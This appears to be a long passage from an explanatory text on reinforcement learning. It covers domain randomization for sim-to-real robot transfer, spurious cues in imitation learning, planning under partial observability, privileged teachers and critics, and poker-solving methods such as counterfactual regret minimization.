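To measure transfer, the researchers used the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. These are the average numbers of targets reached, over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones:

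| Training ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated tests used the hand-set ranges. The two policies that trained for 13.8 days differed only in their training ranges. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges reached almost five times as many targets on the real hand. The last two policies also had more training and computing power, so wider ranges may not explain all of their advantage. The ranges in the widest run were on average at least twice as wide as the hand-set ones.

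In the same project, randomization made learning harder but produced a much more useful result. When the researchers trained new policies with fixed randomization ranges from the start, wider ranges slowed learning, and all of these policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened gradually. Gradual widening recovers some of the lost speed, but it does so by making early training less random. Randomization also made the vision network less accurate in simulation, where its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 6.5 degrees, compared with 4.0 without randomization. On real images, however, the error was 7.8 degrees with randomization and 129 without, about as bad as a random guess.

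### Choosing the ranges

Manually set randomization ranges can become outdated. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 targets on the original robot hand, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after changes to the hardware.

Very wide ranges can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose $a$ in the positioning task can take any value in a range of width $w$. The best fixed gain cancels the middle of the range, so in the worst case each step multiplies the error by $w/2$. With a width of 0.2, at least 90% of the error disappears at every step. With a width of 1, only half of it is sure to disappear, and with a width of 2 or more the error may never shrink. A policy with memory can avoid this slowdown because it needs to be cautious only until it has identified $a$.

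Training over a wide range can also fail if it covers the range poorly. For example, a policy might train only with the values −0.5 and 2.5, and learn to cancel whichever is closer to what it observes. If the true value is 1.2, which is well inside the range, the policy cancels 2.5 and fails, because each step multiplies the position by −1.3.

Another way to use a range of simulator settings is to train more on the difficult ones. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft with an engine strength between 8 and 20, where low values were hardest. Agents trained uniformly on the whole range failed with weak engines, while agents trained only on values from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range. The researchers then built a system that finds difficult settings. A second network is trained to distinguish runs in a randomized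 simulator from runs in a standard one, and the system favors settings where this is easy because the agent behaves differently there. In a puck-pushing task, agents trained this way did better than uniformly trained agents in all but one of the test regions outside the training range. Uniform training sometimes made agents lose skills they had already learned.

Real data can show which settings are realistic as well as difficult. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) repeatedly chose a distribution of parameters, trained a policy on it, measured the policy's performance in the target environment and adjusted the distribution. Compared with a default distribution, this raised performance by 102% on average for a one-legged hopper and by 80% for a two-legged walker. But the default was untuned, and the "real" environment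 was a second simulator. On a physical robot, each adjustment would require new hardware tests. Muratore and colleagues report that methods adapting to real data usually end up performing better than fixed ranges, but require more resources because they need that data.

The choice of method therefore depends on what information is available. Hand-set ranges are reasonable for a few parameters that engineers can measure. Gradual widening has the strongest hardware results of these methods and needs little real data, but it sets the ranges by what the agent can handle, so they may grow to include conditions that never occur. Active sampling makes better use of training time but can't correct a wrong range. Fitting the ranges to real data can correct them, though the result may suit only the hardware the data came from.

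### Errors outside the ranges

Some errors don't correspond to any value of the simulator's parameters. Suppose $a$ is 2.5 and the controller knows it, but each action takes effect one step late. The controller still chooses $u_t=-2.5x_t$, so the position follows

$$x_{t+1}=2.5\,x_t-2.5\,x_{t-1}$$

and swings back and forth, growing by about 58% per step. Training with every possible value of $a$ would not prepare a policy for this delay. Peng and colleagues included varying delays in their simulator, which may be why success fell so sharply when they fixed the time between actions.

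Engineers therefore also try to improve the simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works up to November 2026, describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics was not enough. Its developers first had to model the motors better, and then randomized what remained uncertain. For cloth, rope and other soft objects, more randomization has helped less than changing what the robot transfers from simulation, for example by giving it a ready-made flinging motion.

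### Current practice

Robotics researchers now commonly combine randomization with better simulators and with policies that adapt to recent experience. He and Xu cite a humanoid robot that learned in randomized simulation and then walked outdoors without further training. Its policy adjusted by using a history of observations and actions, without changing its weights. They also report that engineers still choose randomization ranges largely by trial and error, although language models can now propose ranges that match human-designed ones on some tasks. The evidence for transfer is weaker than the number of successful robots suggests. He and Xu graded the main transfer claims of 185 papers and found that only 15 combined a controlled comparison with a measure of how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

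*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) is typical of recent work on humanoids. The simulator randomizes the properties of the robot, its joints and its surroundings at the start of each episode, gives the robot a random push every five seconds and adds noise to its observations. One version of the policy receives the exact positions of the robot's body parts in the room and only the current observation. The other receives ten steps of history but not the exact positions.

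Randomization also helps large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), models trained on clean simulated data did poorly on real robots. Randomizing background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together worked best. Changing these factors in every frame worked better than changing them once per episode, and for background and camera position it raised real-world success by roughly 3% to 8%. Physical parameters differ from factors such as wall color, which the robot has little use for, because it may need to identify its own weight or friction.

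The method has also spread to software agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains tool-using language models on examples with noisy text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant tools, in place of sensor noise, faulty motors and clutter.

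## When seeing less helps a single learner

Randomizing a wall's color during training teaches a robot to ignore the color, and hiding the wall might do the same with less training. An ideal agent would gain nothing from having the wall hidden, since by Good's and Blackwell's theorems free information can't lower its expected utility. But a learner with limited data has to work out which inputs matter, and each extra input gives it another chance to get this wrong.

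### A brake light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its input includes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

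Suppose the driver brakes five times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right in 990 frames, or 99%. A network that responds to pedestrians and is right in 97% of frames looks worse on the recording. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that copies the light never starts braking.

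De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action as an input to standard tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a number on the screen. Networks with this input needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the networks with the input predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not trained on, but scored lower when they played. In the two tasks without images, the comparison networks received random noise in place of the previous action. Both groups therefore had the same number of inputs, so the harm must have come from the information in the previous action.

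Dequan Wang and others had earlier found the same pattern in a realistic driving game, in an experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite. Networks that were given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than networks that weren't, but they drove about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

There are other remedies besides hiding the false cue. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment and favored those that earned the most reward. In the tasks without images, tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs. In another method, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for the situations that result. Both methods work because they reveal what happens when the learner acts on the cue, which recordings of the expert cannot show.

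False cues are a particular problem in partially observable tasks, where an agent needs memory. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that use their memory to infer the previous action and repeat it.

Giving a network an extra input can make it perform worse. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's existing policy fixed and trained a small network to correct it. The network learned from moments when a human operator took over, predicting the operator's action minus the action the policy had proposed. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the existing policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the corrections. When the small network also received the proposed action as an input, success fell to 40%.

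Guo and colleagues explain that the network can subtract the proposed action, which leaves it to learn the operator's entire action from images. They prove that the two learning problems are then equivalent. This would do no harm with unlimited examples, so the harm presumably comes from having few examples. The corrections still helped on average, with the pad covering 51% of its target, against 39% with the existing policy alone.

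### Scoreboards and clouds

Agents that learn by trial and error can also pick up false cues. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. The trained agents responded strongly to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the character advances. Agents that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training score of 5,000.

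When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average scores on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so the result is good evidence that hiding a false cue helped. But the gain was small compared with the gap between training and test scores. Clouds and background textures, which also move as the character advances, were still visible.

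A simple calculation shows how such cues take weight away from useful ones. Suppose the correct action equals a number $s$, which the agent sees directly. It also sees nine background features, each equal to $s$ or $-s$, with signs $g_i$ that are fixed within a level but random between levels. If the agent trains on one level by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, the ten inputs are equally useful and get weights of equal size. In a new level with signs $g'_i$, its action is

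$$\frac{s}{10}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{9} g_i g'_i\Big)$$

which averages only a tenth of the correct value. Without the background, the agent would have given the useful input a weight of 1 and acted correctly in every level. With enough training levels, only the correct weights fit all of them, so more variety can replace hiding.

Song, Jiang and colleagues studied a larger version with 100 useful dimensions and, by default, 1,000 misleading ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading dimensions. Making the policy network deeper or wider reduced the gap, even though it could still represent only linear functions. How much an agent gains from seeing less therefore depends on its network as well as its environment.

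### A control for the point of view

Hiding part of a scene often changes something else too. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, ran into this with agents that followed instructions in a 9-by-9 grid. The agents learned to find ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed. The researchers trained five agents with each of these views:

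| View | Whole room visible | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 0.40 |
| Centered on the agent, 5 by 5 squares | No | 0.60 |
| Centered on the agent, larger than the room | Yes | 0.64 |

The agents generalized better with the small view, as the first two rows show, but Hill and colleagues credit its frame of reference rather than its size. The small view moved with the agent, and the third row shows that a moving view worked just as well when it hid nothing. The agent and the bed can occupy 6,480 different pairs of squares in a fixed view, but a view centered on the agent reduces these to 288 cases because only the bed's position relative to the agent matters.

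The control's images had a slightly lower resolution, and with five agents per view, the data are compatible with the missing information raising accuracy by up to about 0.11 or lowering it by up to about 0.19. But they are not evidence that it helped. The missing information did make the original task harder, since agents with the small view learned more slowly and reached a training accuracy of 0.93 instead of 0.99.

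The Sonic experiment passes this test because the rectangle left the point of view unchanged. Guo and colleagues' experiment, which added and removed a single input, also passes. Results from cropped images are harder to interpret. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), a model answers questions about an image, and an identical copy that sees only a crop acts as its teacher. The teacher has an advantage even though the crop contains no pixels that the full image lacks. The crop may help by removing distractions, but the choice of crop also gives the teacher a hint about where to look, and a model may make out details better if the crop fills its whole input. Blacking out the surroundings without enlarging the crop would rule out the effect of enlargement, but the teacher would still have the hint.

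Attention mechanisms let a network choose which inputs to emphasize, but there is little evidence on whether this helps by narrowing what the network sees. Song, Jiang and colleagues tried an attention model on 100 levels of CoinRun, and it had the lowest test score of 16 networks. It received every pixel of a small image and differed from the others in its whole design, so the result is weak evidence about whether a narrower view would help. In Guo and colleagues' robot, removing a component that weighted the cameras by importance reduced success from 95% to 90%, and the pad's coverage of its target from 80% to 65%. That component can give a camera less weight but doesn't hide it, and removing the component also changes the network.

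### Planning with beliefs

Even when an agent can't see the state, it can plan with its belief, the probability it gives to each possible state. Suppose again that a cloth covers a pile of four or five counters, and the agent believes with probability $p$ that there are five. Taking two counters then wins with probability $p$, and taking one with probability $1-p$. In general, the value of a fixed plan, including its reactions to later observations, is an average over the hidden states:

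$$V^{\text{plan}}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^{\text{plan}}(s)$$

The agent chooses the plan with the highest average. If it can also pay 0.1 to lift the cloth before moving, its best value is

$$V(p)=\max(p,\;1-p,\;0.9)$$

It should lift the cloth whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

This averaging can make the value function simpler, because the jumps between winning and losing piles disappear and a small change in belief changes the value only slightly. Hiding a detail that never affects the best move also saves data. If the counters come in ten colors and a learner keeps separate estimates for each, every estimate uses a tenth of the games and has a standard error about three times as large as it would if the learner ignored color.

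But hidden information also creates much more to plan for. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Some good plans also include actions that only gather information, such as lifting the cloth, which would be unnecessary if the agent could see the pile.

### When observations reveal enough

The worst cases of partial observability, such as the combination lock, have observations that say nothing about what matters. Theorists have found that problems become much easier if observations carry at least some information about every difference between states. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) define a problem as $\gamma$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

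$$\lVert O b-O b'\rVert_1\ge\gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

where $Ob$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. For two states and a glimpse that is right with probability $q$, $\gamma$ equals $2q-1$. It is 1 for a clear view, 0.5 for a glimpse that is right three times in four, and 0 for a coin toss.

Informative observations make a long memory unnecessary. For example, two agents watch an unchanging pile, one starting with a 50% belief in the correct number and the other with 10%. Each correct glimpse triples the odds of the correct number, and each wrong one divides them by three. After nine correct glimpses and three wrong ones, the agents' beliefs are 99.9% and 98.8%, so the starting point hardly matters. Golowich and colleagues use this kind of forgetting of the initial belief to find near-optimal plans in quasipolynomial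 time. For a problem of size $K$, this time grows roughly like $K^{\log K}$, which is faster than any fixed power of $K$ but far slower than exponential growth. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

Their planner knows the rules of the environment. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that has to learn them. It assumes the environment is *weakly revealing*, a condition closely related to observability. The algorithm keeps every model of the environment that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, picks the model whose best policy would earn the highest reward, and follows that policy to collect more data. It needs only a polynomial number of episodes, but the computation can still be intractable.

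*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the condition for planning. It requires only that some rule can guess the state correctly from a single observation with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the chance that at least one of 20 guesses is right is 99.7%. The planner can't identify which guess was right, but it can track the probabilities. This condition allows even two states that always look identical, since a coin toss guesses correctly half the time.

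Learning can still be hard when this condition holds. The combination lock satisfies it with $\rho=0.5$, because each observation leaves only two possible states. Planning is trivial for an agent that knows the secret sequence, but an agent that has to discover it still needs exponentially many attempts. All three results bound the harm from hidden information, but none shows that hiding information helps.

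### Teachers that see too much

In a simulator, a training program can use the full state even if the finished policy will observe only part of it. One common method first trains a teacher with full information, then trains a student with partial information to imitate it. Because the teacher has already learned how to act, the student mainly has to learn how to interpret its partial observations.

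Imitation fails when the student can't infer what the teacher knew. In the game with the cloth, a teacher that sees the pile never takes the penalty for lifting the cloth, so its student doesn't learn to lift it either. The student wins half its games, although lifting the cloth would have given it a value of 0.9.

Imitation can also go wrong when the student can't gather information, because it ignores how bad each mistake is. Suppose a road is dry 60% of the time and icy 40%, and only the teacher can see the ice. On a dry road, driving fast is worth 1 and driving slowly 0.9. On ice, driving fast is worth 0 and driving slowly 1. The teacher drives fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones. A student that copies the teacher's more common choice always drives fast and averages 0.6. Always driving slowly would average 0.94.

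*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that unlimited data does not solve this problem. Its example has one step, two states, two actions and two observations. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the student can lose almost 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also proves that imitation is efficient if the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the current state, because the student can then track the state.

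Whether this is nearly true depends partly on how random the environment is. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers, including a humanoid and a dog, to move using recent camera images. In deterministic simulations, students that imitated a fully informed teacher through DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than agents trained directly by reinforcement learning. As random noise in the motors increased, the advantage shifted toward direct reinforcement learning.

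Their theory offers a reason. In a deterministic world, each observation narrows down the state, and no random change makes it uncertain again. If the state changes unpredictably at every step, old observations are useless, and the student keeps making mistakes. A student with a 1% chance of misreading the state at each step makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step episodes.

Training a teacher with more noise can help its student. When the student's environment had motor noise of 0.2, the best teachers had trained with more noise than that. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the student's environment had no noise. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that a teacher trained with noise acts similarly in similar states, so a student that can't see enough to tell two of them apart makes a smaller error.

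Another approach is to limit what the teacher knows. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) automatically hides from the teacher any information that the student can't infer, such as the location of a goal. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to a representation that the student can also recover from its own observations. Such a teacher may perform worse, but the student can copy everything it does. *Racing the Clock* (2026) directly compares two planners as teachers for robots that search for objects. One planner knows where the object is, and the other has to search room by room. Their students have the same architecture and training settings.

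Language models have the same problem when the teacher sees a solution that the student doesn't. According to *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), which examined 1,000 mathematics problems, a teacher with the full solution keeps following it even when the student has taken a different approach. Its advice can then push the student toward steps that don't follow from what the student has written. In *Look Before You LEAP*, the teacher with the cropped image can show the student what to answer but not how to find the relevant part of the image.

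### Critics that see the state

Another method gives the full state to a *critic*, a network that estimates values and is needed only during training. The policy learns from the critic's estimates but sees only its own observations. Because the policy isn't trained by imitation, it can learn to lift the cloth.

But a critic that sees only the state can mislead it. Five counters are worth more to an agent that has lifted the cloth than to one that hasn't, and such a critic gives both the same value. Lifting the cloth then appears to cost 0.1 and achieve nothing. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) corrects this by giving the critic both the state $s$ and the agent's history $h$. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, its values match those of a critic without privileged information:

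$$\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big(V(h,s)\big)=V(h)$$

The policy therefore still learns in the right direction on average. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends this result to any extra information available during training, such as a partial reading of the state.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains why the extra information speeds up learning. An agent with limited memory may treat two different situations as one, which adds errors to an ordinary critic's estimates. For linear critics, access to the state removes those error terms. But Cai and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm can still need more than a polynomial number of episodes in observable problems. Their version, which first learns to estimate beliefs and then averages the critic's values over them, needs only polynomially many. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reports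 that a detailed theoretical justification is still missing for agents that use privileged information to learn a model of the world.

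## Poker and other games with hidden information

Poker is random because the deck is shuffled, and partially observable because some cards are face down. The deal supplies varied starting positions, much as dice do in backgammon, and would do so even if everyone played with their cards face up. The hidden cards make predictable play exploitable. An opponent who notices that a player bets only with strong cards can fold to every bet. Predictable play is also exploitable in games without chance, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

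### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and take one card, which the other can't see. The first player either bets 1 more chip or checks, which means declining to bet. After a bet, the second player can call, by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can either check or bet 1 chip. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 chips if a bet is called, and 1 otherwise.

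In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker has a family of them, one for each value of $b$ from 0 to 1/3:

| Card | First player | Second player, after a check | Second player, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability $b$, otherwise checks and folds to a bet | Bets with probability 1/3 | Folds |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet with probability $b+1/3$ | Checks | Calls with probability 1/3 |
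| King | Bets with probability $3b$, otherwise checks and calls a bet | Bets | Calls |

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, so one bet in four is a bluff. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. The second player should always call with the queen if the first player bluffs more often than this, and always fold it if the first player bluffs less often.

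The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever the value of $b$. With $b=0$, for example, the average result is −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, and the mean of these is −1/18.

If the cards were face up, the deal would still be random, but neither player would need to randomize. The player with the lower card would fold to any bet, and each player would win 1 chip in half of the deals. With hidden cards, a good strategy has to be *mixed*, meaning that it chooses some actions at random. Without random choices, the first player's best strategy loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to an opponent who knows it, three times the equilibrium loss. The difference, 1/9 of a chip, is the strategy's *exploitability*, which measures how much worse it does against a best-responding opponent than equilibrium play would.

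### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method for finding such strategies in much larger games. Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, works with *information sets*. An information set contains all the situations that a player can't tell apart, such as holding the queen and facing a bet when the opponent may have the jack or the king. Kuhn poker has twelve, six for each player, and a strategy assigns probabilities to the actions in each of them. The algorithm runs as follows:

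1. Make every action equally likely in every information set.
2. Go through all deals and all sequences of moves, and calculate the average value of each action against the opponent's current strategy. Weight each situation by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring it about, as if the player had tried to get there. This "as if" is the counterfactual part.
3. Subtract the value of the player's current mix from the value of each action. The result is the *regret* for not having taken that action. Add it to the action's running total.
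4. In the next round, choose actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, ignoring negative ones.
5. Repeat, and keep an average of each player's strategies, weighted by how likely the player's own earlier moves were to lead to each information set.

In the first round of Kuhn poker, the first player bets the jack and the king equally often. With the queen, the second player would lose 1 by folding but break even on average by calling. The second player currently calls half the time and loses 0.5 on average, so the regret for calling is positive and the second player calls every such bet in the next round. Bluffing with the jack eventually becomes unprofitable, and the first player does it less. Calling then does worse than folding, and the second player begins to fold again.

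The strategies of individual rounds may never settle down, but their average does. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. After $T$ rounds, the first player's total regret $R_1$ is how much more the best single strategy would have won against the same sequence of opponents, and $R_2$ is the same for the second player:

$$R_1=\max_x\sum_t u(x,y_t)-\sum_t u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-\min_y\sum_t u(x_t,y)$$

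In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the actual payoffs cancel when the two are added. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average strategies. The left side is the sum of their exploitabilities. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low in each information set keeps the total low as well. The totals grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the bound on exploitability shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth. With three or more players the payoffs don't cancel in this way, and the guarantee disappears.

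The basic algorithm goes through every deal in every round, so it doesn't need to explore, and lucky cards add no noise to its calculations. The random deal therefore can't help it the way dice may have helped TD-Gammon.

### Three poker programs

By 2015, a variant of CFR had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size. A perfect opponent could win only about one milli-big-blind (mbb) per hand from the solution, which is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand.

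The no-limit game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many to solve in advance. These were the main matches against professionals:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result, mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | A team of specialists | 80,000 | −91 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 top specialists | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +48 |

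The margins reflect the strength of the opponents as much as that of the programs. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that only 11 of their 33 players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 mbb, and its win was statistically significant against ten of them. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, faced stronger opponents.

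Pluribus played six-player poker, where CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium and an equilibrium would not guarantee good results. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm nevertheless found it stronger than top professionals, with a margin of 48 mbb and a standard error of 25. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

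### Positions that can't be solved separately

A chess program can analyze a position without knowing how the game reached it, but a poker program cannot. Brown and Sandholm (2017) illustrate this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game called Coin Toss. The first player sees how a coin has landed and either sells it or plays on. Selling is worth 0.50 if the coin shows heads and −0.50 if it shows tails. If the first player plays on, the second player has to guess the side. The first player loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong.

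The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns the first player 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling. Swapping the two sale prices raises the right frequency to 75%, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing stay the same.

A single agent can plan from its belief about the hidden state, as in the game with the cloth, but in Coin Toss a belief is not enough. When both players follow an equilibrium and the first plays on, heads and tails are equally likely, so both guesses look equally good. A program that planned from this belief might always guess heads. The first player could then sell with heads and play on with tails, for an average of 0.75 instead of 0. The belief was correct only as long as the first player had no reason to change strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that solving positions from beliefs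 in this way produces highly exploitable play in practice.

Libratus calculated a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and refined it during play. To avoid creating new weaknesses, it took into account what the opponent could have won elsewhere in the game. DeepStack calculated its strategy afresh at each decision. It tracked the probability of each hand it might hold and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It looked a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate the values beyond that. The network had trained on millions of situations with random cards, pot sizes and probabilities for the players' hands, so the variety in its training came from the programmers rather than from the deals in ordinary play.

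### How luck hides skill

Even 80,000 hands may not be enough to separate players of clearly different skill. DeepStack's raw margin was a little over four standard errors, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, a player with an edge of 50 mbb would need about a million hands for the edge to reach two standard errors. Human matches of that length are hardly feasible. The Libratus match took 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

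*AIVAT* (2016) describes how to remove much of the luck from the results. In Kuhn poker with $b=0$, the king is worth 7/6 to the first player, while the average over all cards is −1/18. An evaluator can subtract the difference, 11/9, from the result whenever the first player gets the king, and add 17/18 for the jack and 5/18 for the queen. These corrections average to zero, so they don't favor either player. AIVAT makes similar corrections for later cards and for the program's own random choices. If the estimated values are inaccurate, it removes less of the luck but the results remain unbiased.

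For DeepStack, this reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision required about 1/44 as many hands. The estimated margin fell slightly, from 492 to 486 mbb, but was now more than 20 standard errors from zero.

### Why self-play can go in circles

CFR needs to average its strategies because learners with opposing interests tend to chase each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 chip if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Let $x$ be the first player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is $xy$, and in equilibrium both numbers are zero. If each player follows the gradient of their own payoff with steps of size $\eta$, then

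$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x$$

Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$, the squared distance from equilibrium, by $1+\eta^2$. The players' strategies spiral slowly outward around the equilibrium until their choices become predictable.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a broad class of learning methods cycles in such games. These methods use a regularizer to smooth each player's reactions, but they cycle whichever regularizer is chosen. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extended the result to games with several moves and hidden information, and showed that changing the rewards can stop the cycling.

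Suppose each player of matching pennies also pays a penalty for being predictable, $\alpha x^2/2$ for the first and $\alpha y^2/2$ for the second. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$$

which is below 1 only if $\eta<2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, steps of 0.1 multiply it by 0.990, so the players spiral inward. Steps of 0.3 multiply it by 1.031, and they spiral outward despite the penalty. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

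In matching pennies, the penalty doesn't change the equilibrium, because equal probabilities are already best. In Coin Toss, it would pull the second player's probability of guessing heads from 25% toward 50%. A program should therefore weaken the penalty as it learns, and reduce its step size to match.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, combined both controls in *magnetic mirror descent*. In each information set, the next strategy is

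$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(q(a)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big)$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and KL measures how much two strategies differ. The first penalty keeps the strategy close to a fixed reference $\rho$. If $\rho$ chooses all actions equally often, this works like an entropy bonus. The second penalty limits how far the strategy moves in one update. On small games, the method was competitive with CFR without averaging its strategies. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that the strategies of a policy gradient method in self-play come close to a regularized equilibrium at some point in such games.

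Ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO also have an entropy bonus and limit the size of updates. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with four more specialized algorithms in 7,000 training runs. The five games included Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, and all were small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. None of the specialized algorithms outperformed the policy gradient methods, and most did clearly worse.

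Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used too little entropy regularization, but their runs did not isolate its effect. Four of the five games were also rather similar, training stopped after 10 million steps, and only one algorithm represented each older family. The results show that well-tuned simple self-play can work in these games, but not that it always will.

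### Stratego and fog-of-war chess

Hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only in battle. Stratego's rules involve no chance. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform, but DeepNash did not surpass the best humans.

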